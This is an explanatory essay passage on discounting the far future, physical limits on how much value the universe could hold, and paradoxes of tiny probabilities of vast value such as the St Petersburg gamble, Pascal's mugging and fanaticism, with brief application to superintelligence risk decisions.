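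Nordhaus instead chose his figures to match the returns that investors actually earn. One defence of this is that a democratic government should arguably respect how its citizens weigh the present against the future. But market returns mostly reflect how people weigh money now against money later in their own lives, and future generations can't vote or lend. So market returns are useful for comparing a public project with other investments, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a life in 500 years matters.

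### When the right rate is uncertain

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Martin Weitzman (1998) argued that people who are unsure of the right discount rate should use a lower one for more distant benefits. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. Weitzman averages the present values at the two rates, then finds the single rate that would produce that average.

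| $1,000 due in | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 100 years | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | $6.74 | Almost nothing | $3.37 | 1.1% |

At 7%, the distant future counts for almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. As the period gets longer, the equivalent rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

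Christian Gollier objected that averaging present values is arbitrary, as he explains in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009). One could instead average what a dollar invested today would be worth later. After a century, it would be worth $2.72 at 1% or about $1,097 at 7%, an average of about $550. A single rate of 6.3% would produce the same average, and this equivalent rate rises towards the highest possible rate as the period gets longer.

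Expected utility helps resolve the conflict, because a dollar isn't equally useful in both cases. If investments earn 7% for a century, people will probably be very rich and gain little from another dollar, so the $1,097 should get less weight. Gollier and Weitzman later sat on a panel of 12 economists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to a summary by Cropper, Gollier and colleagues, the panel found the theoretical arguments for a declining rate compelling.

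The effect also depends on how long rates stay high or low. If they changed at random every year, the highs and lows would largely cancel out over a century. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect and found that the distant future should be discounted at a significantly lower rate than today's.

Uncertainty about the discount rate can make the expected total infinite even when every possible rate would make it finite. Suppose wellbeing is constant, and the only reason to discount it is a yearly extinction risk that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%. Humanity's expected future is finite at every rate above zero, but it is so long at rates very close to zero that the average across all rates is infinite. Ruling out rates below 0.001% would bring the average down to about 700 years,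 but it is hard to see what evidence could justify that particular limit.

### A reason or a convenience?

Some economists defend pure time preference by arguing that calculations break down without it. Futures worth 7 and 6 units a year for ever both have infinite total value, so comparing the totals doesn't rank the first higher. If the value of a year never exceeds some fixed limit, any positive discount rate makes the totals finite, and the first future then ranks higher.

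Partha Dasgupta replies that an arbitrarily small discount rate would keep the total finite. At 0.1% a year, one unit a year for ever is worth 1,000 units. At 0.0001%, it is worth a million. Both totals are finite, so wanting to avoid infinity is no reason to prefer either rate, even though the second makes the future a thousand times as valuable. Someone who wants a rate of 1% or 2% needs another argument for it. We can also rank some endless streams of value without discounting, and Gollier points out that we can often tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing which future would be best.

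A positive discount rate doesn't always keep the value finite either. Trammell and Jones estimate that the utility of an American's remaining life grew by about 2.3% a year between 1940 and 2024. If yearly welfare grew that fast for ever, the rates of pure time preference that Stern, Nordhaus and Weitzman used would all be too low to make the total finite. Discounting also leaves the expected value of a St Petersburg gamble that pays out next year infinite, because it reduces every prize by the same proportion.

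Extinction risk is a better reason to discount than wanting a finite total, because the risk is a fact about the world. But anyone who discounts because of extinction risk has to accept an infinite total if the evidence shows that the risk falls fast enough.

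## Could the physical universe hold unlimited value?

Even if extinction risk keeps falling, humanity can have an endless future only if physics allows one. People need matter and energy to live, and simulated minds would need them to run. According to the standard theory of cosmology, we can only ever use a limited amount of either.

### How much is within reach

In 1998, astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up. They attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. If its density never changes, as the standard theory assumes, distant galaxies will recede so fast that even light sent from Earth today will never reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those we can see, and they contain 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The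 *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach. So even if the whole universe is infinite, we could reach only a finite part of it.

Ord estimates that the reachable region contains about 10^70 joules of energy. About 69% of that is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use, and matter accounts for the remaining 3 × 10^69 joules, roughly.

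Energy limits computation, and therefore thought, if minds run on brains or computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat proportional to the temperature. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and at that temperature 3 × 10^69 joules would be enough for about 10^92 erasures. Space will cool as it expands, but in about 1.4 trillion years faint radiation from the edge of the reachable region will stop the cooling at around 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. The same energy would then be enough for about 10^122 erasures. Ord treats such figures as upper bounds, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold.

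A computer that never erased anything could avoid the energy use that Landauer's principle requires, but Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a computer's energy also limits its speed. Each joule allows at most about 6 × 10^33 operations per second, so a computer with finite energy can perform only finitely many operations in a finite time.

The universe can also store only a limited amount of information. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the information inside a sphere can't exceed an amount proportional to its radius times its energy. Storing more information in the same space takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) calculate a limit of 8.3 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*. The reachable universe therefore has a finite number of possible states, though writing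 that number down would take more than 10^121 digits.

### How many lives could it support?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses for each century that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed 10^13 stars, each supporting 10 billion people, which gives 10^23 lives. If each star instead powers computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a brain takes 10^17 operations per second, his estimate rises to 10^38 lives.

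Bostrom later considered a much larger region and estimated how many lives it could ever support. The table compares his figures with those for a future confined to Earth and with the maximum that Landauer's limit would allow.

| Assumptions | Possible lives |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^17 |
| Virgo Supercluster, one century, biological people | 10^23 |
| Virgo Supercluster, one century, simulated people | 10^38 |
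| 10^18 to 10^20 stars, in total, biological people | 10^35 |
| 10^18 to 10^20 stars, in total, simulated people | 10^58 |
| All reachable matter as fuel, simulated people, today's temperature | 10^66 |
| All reachable matter as fuel, simulated people, lowest temperature | 10^96 |

The last two rows assume that people could turn all matter into usable energy, that each operation erases one bit, and that a life lasts a century. These figures are far too optimistic as forecasts, because stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and even dropping matter into black holes would release only about 5.7% of its mass as energy.

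Waiting for the universe to cool multiplies the estimate by 10^30, and replacing biological people with simulated ones multiplies it by at least 10^15. Someone who doubts that simulated people would be conscious should therefore use a far lower figure. Other assumptions change the estimate less. Ord's newer star count is between 10 and 100,000 times Bostrom's later one, while limiting spacecraft to a tenth of the speed of light would cut the matter they could reach to a thousandth. Other civilisations may also have settled some of the region first.

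Limited matter also rules out endless growth at today's rates. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times as large in 100,000 years. By then people could have spread through little more than the Milky Way, which has enough mass for about 4 × 10^40 human bodies. Even if all that mass became people, each would have to produce some 10^819 times as much as the whole world does now. Sandberg and Manheim add that matter can form only finitely many arrangements, so the number of possible new goods is finite too. If they are right, Trammell's new kinds of goods could raise welfare for a very long time, but not forever.

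### From finite physics to bounded value

Sandberg and Manheim conclude that value itself has a ceiling. Their argument needs four premises:

1. People can affect only a finite region of the universe, for a finite time.
2. That region has only finitely many distinguishable histories.
3. The value of an outcome depends only on which of those histories occurs.
4. No history has infinite value.

A finite list of finite numbers always has a largest member, so some outcome would be the best possible.

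The limit on time matters as much as the limit on space, because even one person who lived forever could have a life of unlimited value. Sandberg and Manheim expect useful activity to end because the stars will burn out, ordinary matter will decay and black holes will evaporate. The decay of matter is the least certain of these, since nobody has observed a proton decaying. Even then, random fluctuations might very rarely assemble a thinking brain, and endless time would produce infinitely many of them. Sandberg and Manheim set these brains aside because nothing we do could change how many there are, unless we could destroy space itself.

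The limits on information support the second premise but don't prove it. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) says only that the possibilities in our part of the universe may be finite. Physics could also be continuous, with infinitely many states between any two. Sandberg and Manheim reply that noise would still prevent anyone from storing or reading unlimited information. Their reply is enough if differences that nobody could ever detect don't affect value.

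Someone who believes in immortal souls would reject the third premise. Sandberg and Manheim answer that any value that guides a decision must be represented in a physical brain, which can hold only finitely many different values. But that limit on brains doesn't limit how good things can be. Mathematicians also reason about infinity with finite brains and finite proofs.

The fourth premise seems to exclude people who think one thing is infinitely better than another, such as a human life compared with bananas. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can often represent this preference. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas. If a life is worth one banana more than that, no possible number of bananas outweighs it.

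This works when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. A person might prefer any chance of saving a life, however small, to a galaxy of bananas. But with the finite numbers, a one-in-10^50 chance of saving a life is worth less than one banana. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a probability can be too small to be meaningful. If no evidence could convince you that an outcome had happened, they argue, you shouldn't let it affect your choice. Yet people often care about things they will never learn about, such as what happens to their children after they themselves are dead.

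Even if all four premises are true, the ceiling may be too high to stop enormous values from dominating a decision.

### Endless thought on finite energy

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue forever. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* describes his aim as performing an infinite number of computations with a finite amount of energy.

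Dyson assumed that a creature's speed of thought would be proportional to its temperature, and its rate of energy use to the square of its temperature. Suppose its temperature drops to half its starting level in the second million years, a third in the third, and so on. Its total thinking is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. Its total energy use is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. Very cold creatures could not shed their waste heat quickly enough, so Dyson proposed that they hibernate for longer and longer periods while they cooled.

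Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that accelerating expansion defeats this plan. If dark energy is constant, the creature can't cool below about 10^−30 kelvin without running a refrigerator, which uses energy. Its thinking then requires a minimum amount of energy, and the creature eventually runs out.

Some of their objections apply even if the universe's expansion is not accelerating. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every alarm clock eventually fails. They also argue that no civilisation could collect infinite energy in any expanding universe, because matter thins out faster than machines can gather it. A computer that used almost no energy might run for ever, but with limited memory it could perform only finitely many different computations before repeating itself.

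Dyson answered that the scheme could still work for analogue life, which doesn't process information in digital steps, but *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which describes the exchange, notes that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The point about repetition is weaker as an objection to unlimited value. If a happy experience is as good the thousandth time, an endless loop of such experiences would have unlimited value, even if the creature never had a new thought.

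### Is dark energy weakening?

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. According to Ord, people can reach only finitely many galaxies as long as w stays between −1 and −1/3. If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no limit on how many galaxies people could eventually reach.

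Recent measurements suggest that w may be changing. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the original evidence, which used a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, reached 4.2 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what a theory predicts, and physicists usually want 5 before they announce a discovery. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues combined the full Dark Energy Survey with other data and found 3.0 sigma (*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, 2026). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a departure that large about once in 370 tries. When they left out one type of data at a time, the result ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma.

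Later results are mixed:

| Source | Finding on changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) | No evidence, if the early universe was more opaque than usually assumed |
| *SPT-3G D1* (2026) | Below 3 sigma with two of three supernova samples |
| *Supernovae Unite* (2026) | Tightest constraints so far, and the preference for change persists |
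| Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* | 2.4 sigma, mainly from distance measurements |

Experts disagree about how to interpret this. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what the standard theory predicts, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that this interpretation is wrong. *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) rebuts a more radical 2025 claim that the expansion isn't accelerating at all.

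In Abbott and colleagues' best fit to all their data, w is now −0.82 and rising. If their formula continued to hold, w would pass −1/3 when distances between galaxies had grown by another 77%. But they fitted the formula to past observations, and extending it much further gives absurd values. The measurements therefore weaken the case for a permanent limit but don't show that the limit will disappear.

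Weaker dark energy could also shorten the future. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a collapsing universe could perform unlimited computation before the end, but his argument depends on special assumptions about how it collapses.

If the expansion merely slowed, the minimum temperature would keep falling, and Ord thinks Dyson's scheme might just be possible. But he doubts that people would gain unlimited resources. Most matter might decay before anyone reached it, and other civilisations would eventually occupy the surrounding space, leaving each with a finite share.

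### New universes and unknown physics

People might instead escape to another universe. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) discusses making a new universe as a response to the death of this one. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that no civilisation can last for ever, but suggests that ours might send messages or even representatives to future civilisations, which could do the same in turn. Accelerating expansion wouldn't rule this out, because a new universe would have its own space and energy. But people would have to act before their own energy ran out, and nobody knows how to do any of this.

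Unknown physics might also let people travel faster than light or extract energy from dark energy, whose total amount grows as space expands. Sandberg and Manheim think such loopholes are unlikely. Settling space forever would require several separate parts of current physics to be wrong, and new theories have often added limits, as relativity did by ruling out faster-than-light travel.

When Dyson published his scheme in 1979, astronomers didn't know that the universe's expansion was accelerating. That discovery, in 1998, counted heavily against his scheme, but another discovery about dark energy could revive it.

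### A small chance that the physics is wrong

Even if someone is almost certain of these limits, the expected value of the future is still infinite. Suppose a physicist is 99.9999% sure that the future can contain at most 10^96 lives, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that unknown laws allow infinitely many. If every life adds the same value, the first possibility contributes at most about 10^96 lives to the expected total. The second contributes a millionth of infinity, which is still infinity. Greater confidence in the limits doesn't change this unless the chance of error is exactly zero.

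Unknown laws of physics could dominate the expected value even if they allowed only a finite number of lives. If they allowed 10^200 lives, a one-in-a-million chance that they hold would contribute 10^194 expected lives, vastly more than known physics permits. If the possible numbers of lives were all finite but had no upper limit, the expected value could still be infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. It would stay finite only if the probabilities fell fast enough as the numbers rose.

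Sandberg and Manheim accept that any chance of error in their argument makes the expected value infinite. They reply that some common arguments for maximising expected value assume that people can repeat or hedge a bet, which nobody can do with a bet on the laws of physics. Physics can't settle whether such tiny chances should guide decisions at all, because that is a question about rational choice.

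A limit on utility, unlike a limit on resources, would prevent a tiny chance of endless life from dominating a decision, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. In the bounded formula that Bostrom uses as a check, an endless life is worth only 6.8 times as much as 40 years of life, so a one-in-a-million chance of living forever adds less than a millionth of the value of an endless life.

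## Should a tiny chance of enormous value decide what we do?

If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the expected value of a choice may depend almost entirely on extremely unlikely outcomes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of this problem in 1713, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve it.

### The St Petersburg gamble

In the modern version of Bernoulli's game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Suppose the prizes are extra years of happy life and every year is worth the same. The expected number of years is then

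1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This total has no limit, although every possible prize is finite. Half of all players win just two years, and only one in 1,024 wins more than 1,024 years. Yet someone who maximises expected years would give up a guaranteed million years to play once.

Bernoulli's prizes were money, and he thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli explained that each extra coin is worth less than the last. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the problem returns if the prizes don't lose value like this, or if they grow faster. If the prizes are years of life, and their utility has Bostrom's curvature of 0.26, the game is worth about as much as nine certain years. If the prizes are instead 4, 16, 64 and so on, its expected utility is infinite again. For any unbounded utility function,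 some list of prizes makes the expected utility infinite, but this can't happen if utility has a ceiling, because a gamble can't be worth more than the best possible prize.

Nobody could guarantee such prizes. But as with the chance of unknown laws of physics, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the game was genuine would make the expected value infinite.

### Pascal's mugging

A gamble with a single finite prize can cause similar trouble. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed one such case, Pascal's mugging, in 2007, and Bostrom developed it in 2009. A stranger asks you for a little money and promises an enormous reward. In Kosonen's version, the reward is a thousand quadrillion happy days in "the Seventh Dimension". If you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him gains you 1,000 happy days in expectation. If you refuse, he can promise a larger reward.

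One reply is that bigger promises are less credible. If a promise ten times as large is always at least ten times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to think bigger promises are this much less likely when the reward is a huge number of other people's lives. If a great many people exist, few of them can control what happens to all the rest, so you are unlikely to be one who can. Kosonen answers that this reason is weaker when the stranger offers to prolong your own life.

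De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that credibility can't fall fast enough for a broad class of ideal reasoners. These reasoners consider every environment a computer program could simulate and give each a probability above zero. The probabilities may shrink as programs get longer, but a computer must be able to calculate a minimum for each.

The proof works because huge numbers can have short descriptions. Writing "10^1000 years" takes one more character than writing "10^100 years". If each extra character makes a promise 100 times less likely, the longer promise has a hundredth of the probability but 10^900 times the payoff. As programs get longer, the largest number they can output grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, a result closely related to the halting problem. So for any penalty on long programs that a computer can calculate,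 there are infinitely many environments whose utility is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each adds at least one unit to the expected total, as each toss does in the St Petersburg gamble.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined, so the reasoner can't use it to choose between policies. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc had reached a similar result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proving that a utility function that a computer can calculate gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

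De Blanc's 2009 proof assumes that the reasoner cares only about what it perceives, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. Ways to avoid the result include dropping that assumption, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, and ruling out some of the environments. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be simplest. The theorem shows that considering every computable possibility doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't show that any actual person's expected utility is infinite, since nobody considers every possible program.

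*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the utility function must also be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without continuity, an agent might need to take a certain action eventually but always do better by waiting one more step. If it keeps waiting, it never acts. A developer would have the same problem if delaying a launch by another year always made it more valuable.

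### Fifty thousand good trades

The difficulty also arises for people who don't maximise expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. Each time she accepts, he offers another trade that multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

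| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an excellent deal, but if she accepts all 50,000 she will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such tickets must have at least one of these properties:

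- **Reckless:** an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any sure good.
- **Timid:** it can be right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- **Non-transitive:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then for any ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower chance of working. Suppose we start with a guaranteed year of life and keep trading for better tickets. If each trade lowers the chance by 0.1% of its current value, the chance falls to one in a million after 13,809 trades. Smaller cuts would also reach one in a million, but after more trades. Each ticket is better than the one before, so if the theory is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The same argument works for any sure good and any target probability, so the theory is reckless.

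Giving up transitivity creates its own problem. Suppose a woman prefers each new ticket to the one before but also prefers the first to the last. She would pay a small fee for every trade, then pay again to get her first ticket back, and end up with her original ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

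A choice between two schedules for superintelligence could resemble one of the devil's trades. Suppose a slower schedule gives people a 90% chance of living 1,400 years, and a faster one gives them an 89.91% chance of living 14,000 years because better treatments arrive while they are still alive. If every year counts equally, the faster schedule raises their expected lifespan from 1,260 years to about 12,590. It is also slightly better under Bostrom's bounded formula, because 14,000 years are worth about 0.4% more than 1,400. But someone using that formula would refuse to speed up again on the same terms, since 140,000 years are worth almost no more than 14,000. Someone who put no ceiling on the value of a longer life might accept every such offer, and after 693 of them her chance of survival would be down to 45%.

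Known physics limits how many times the number of lives could grow tenfold. Going from 8 billion lives to 10^96, the most that Landauer's limit would allow, takes about 86 tenfold gains. If success were certain at first and each gain reduced its chance by 0.1%, the chance would still be about 92% after all 86. But if each gain halved the chance, it would end up below one in 10^25, even though the expected number of lives would rise fivefold each time. Maximizing expected lives could therefore lead to reckless choices even in a finite universe.

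### The price of timidity

In *Summary*, a short guide to Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis finds timidity easier to accept when the stakes are years of our own lives than when they are other people's lives. If each ticket saved ten times as many people as the last, refusing a trade would mean letting vast numbers die to avoid a 0.1% risk.

Timidity can also affect choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life come extremely close to the ceiling on value. You can choose between two bets on a coin toss. One gives you 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the extra years add almost no value, the extra second of misery on tails can make the second bet worse.

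Beckstead and Thomas's most striking objection is that timid theories make our choices depend on events we can't influence. In an example with invented numbers, drug A will save a trillion lives if a certain scientific theory is true, which has a probability of 10%. Drug B will save a million lives in a different case, which has a probability of 0.01%. Whatever we do, another civilisation's drug in a distant galaxy will save a million lives if the same scientific theory is true.

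| | Theory true (10%) | Drug B works (0.01%) | Neither (89.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | A trillion saved | None | None |
| Drug B | None | A million saved | None |
| Distant galaxy | A million saved | None | None |

Suppose utility has a ceiling of 1, and saving a million lives has a utility of 0.9999. If we count only our own galaxy, drug A has an expected utility of about 0.1 and drug B has 0.0001. If we include the distant galaxy, drug A's expected utility is still about 0.1, because an extra million lives add almost nothing to a trillion. But drug B's rises to 0.1001 × 0.9999, slightly more than 0.1. We should therefore choose drug B, although drug A is a thousand times more likely to work and would save a million times as many people.

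A ceiling on value can also encourage bets on unlikely events. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that past generations lived equally well. If the historians are right, total value is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds very little. If a conspiracy hid a terrible past, helping even a few people adds much more. So it may be better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than one that helps everyone only if the historians are right.

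### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. His example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research into how minds might run on an exotic form of matter in the far future, along the lines of Dyson's scheme for endless life, and has a minuscule chance of making a vast number of happy lives possible. If that number is large enough, Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better.

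Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust our reaction to the charity example. But we understand 10^50,000 years of life no better than we understand small probabilities, so we should also distrust the intuition that each of the devil's trades is an improvement.

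A different argument starts from each person's prospects. Tarsney (2026) examines a version of it in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*. Suppose there are a thousand groups of a billion possible people. One plan is certain to create one group, chosen at random. The other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating all thousand groups, and otherwise creates nobody. Under both plans, each possible person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a happy life. If only individuals' prospects matter, the plans are equally good, so a slightly larger prize would make the gamble better. The same reasoning applies to a trillion groups and a one-in-a-trillion chance.

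On the person-affecting view, this argument is much weaker. It can still apply to rescuing people who already exist, but there are only about 8 billion of them. Tarsney isn't convinced even on the impersonal view, because the principles behind the argument contradict one another when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns what we might learn later. Suppose you prefer a safe option to a long shot, but are unsure how much good there has been elsewhere, for example in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that with the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot can give the world a better chance of reaching any given level of total value. That seems a decisive reason to choose it. But if archaeologists settled the question, you would go back to preferring the safe option, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to know what you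 would conclude after more research and yet refuse to conclude it now.

### A gamble that is better than all its prizes

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that reckless theories violate the same principle. If one of two separate St Petersburg games always pays an extra year, that game is clearly better. But any prize you win in it will be finite, so you know in advance that once you learn what you have won, you would rather swap it for the other game, which you haven't played yet.

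Kosonen describes how a trader could exploit these preferences. The trader offers to let you make the swap for $100 after you learn your prize, or to cancel that offer now for $50. You know you will be tempted to swap, so you pay the $50, even though you could have kept your game for free by refusing both offers.

The principle in question extends Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer A whether you learned that an event will happen or that it won't, you should prefer A now. Reckless theories can satisfy the extended principle when there are finitely many things you might learn, but they violate it when there are infinitely many, as in a St Petersburg game.

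Reckless theories also conflict with principles of dominance. It seems obvious that if A is better than every possible result of B, then A is better than B. Yet a St Petersburg game is better than every prize it could pay, so by this principle it would be better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory leads to such a gamble. From any starting prize, recklessness guarantees a second prize so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than each of its prizes. The only way to avoid this result is to deny an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

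Russell also shows that reckless theories can't always ignore distant galaxies. Let W be the number of happy lives produced by a St Petersburg game, which is 2, 4, 8 and so on. Games X and Y produce 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so each is worse than W. If distant events don't matter, W lives here and W lives in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But we can use one extra coin to link the games:

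| Extra coin | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

X still produces 1 life half the time, 3 lives a quarter of the time and so on, and so does Y. But X and Y together always produce 2W lives, exactly as many as W here and W there, so they can't be both worse than that pair and equally good.

This weakens the objection to timidity but doesn't remove it. Timid theories give strange answers in simple cases like the two drugs, while Russell's example needs infinitely many possible outcomes. A rule that distant events don't matter is consistent when limited to finite cases, and together with some other plausible principles, this limited rule implies recklessness. But Russell doubts that anyone can justify the limited rule without also justifying the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is true. Wilkinson's later paper,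 *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a related argument for recklessness against these criticisms.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution was to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignored. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested one in 2 quadrillion. Nick Smith, another philosopher, argues that rational people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to.

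Any threshold still lets some very unlikely outcomes decide what we do. Under Monton's, a person should give up any sure good for a chance just above one in 2 quadrillion if the prize is large enough. Whether a threshold excludes an outcome can also depend on how we describe it. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of one half, while every detailed way of spending those years has a probability far below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the very best and worst possible results, except to break ties. But then saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

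Small chances can also add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although together they would probably have succeeded. Similarly, suppose 20,000 AI teams each run an experiment with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. By Buffon's threshold, every team could ignore its own risk, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. The teams could avoid this by considering their combined risk, but then each team's decision would depend on what strangers were doing.

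### Risk aversion and ceilings

Ordinary caution doesn't prevent recklessness either. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function, which prevents recklessness only if the curve flattens enough to put a ceiling on utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents attitudes to risk separately from utility, by changing the weight given to probabilities. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of winning, so that a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. The prize must then be worth a million times as much to tempt her, but if utility is unbounded, such a prize always exists.

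A ceiling on utility removes the infinite expectations in the St Petersburg gamble and de Blanc's theorem, and it is compatible with both dominance and the extended sure-thing principle. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require one. The ceiling has to be fairly low, because someone with a high enough ceiling will still pay Pascal's mugger.

Limiting value causes problems beyond sensitivity to distant events. Kosonen shows that if value depends on the sum of everyone's wellbeing but has a ceiling, an option can rank best even though it is better for nobody and worse for some people. A floor, or limit on how bad things can get, may be even harder to accept. Near the floor, a chance of giving one more person a lollipop could outweigh an equally likely chance of vastly more unhappy lives. But someone who accepts a ceiling without a floor is reckless about harm,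 and would choose certain disaster over a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one.

Someone who believes that value has a ceiling can still be reckless if she is unsure that this theory is right. Suppose she is 99% confident in it. If she maximises expected utility across theories, her overall utility function is unbounded, because 1% of an unbounded quantity is still unbounded. She could avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most likely, but then she would ignore every other theory, however likely it was.

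Tarsney argues that rational people can have a range of attitudes to long shots, though not the most extreme ones. This middle position fits the arguments better than a firm verdict for either side, since each side has to reject something that seems obvious. However, it means that two governments could agree on every fact about superintelligence, make opposite choices and both be rational.

### Is superintelligence a case of this kind?

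The main probabilities in the debate about superintelligence are not tiny. Bostrom's example uses a 50% risk of catastrophe, and even a 1% risk is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Taking such a risk seriously, like wearing a seat belt, doesn't require accepting a reckless theory.

One person deciding whether to help can have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Russell cites an estimate by Bostrom that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10^24 would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. A donor who acted on that estimate would almost certainly achieve nothing. A government that could cut the risk from 10% to 5% faces a much more ordinary choice, even if the same catastrophe is at stake.

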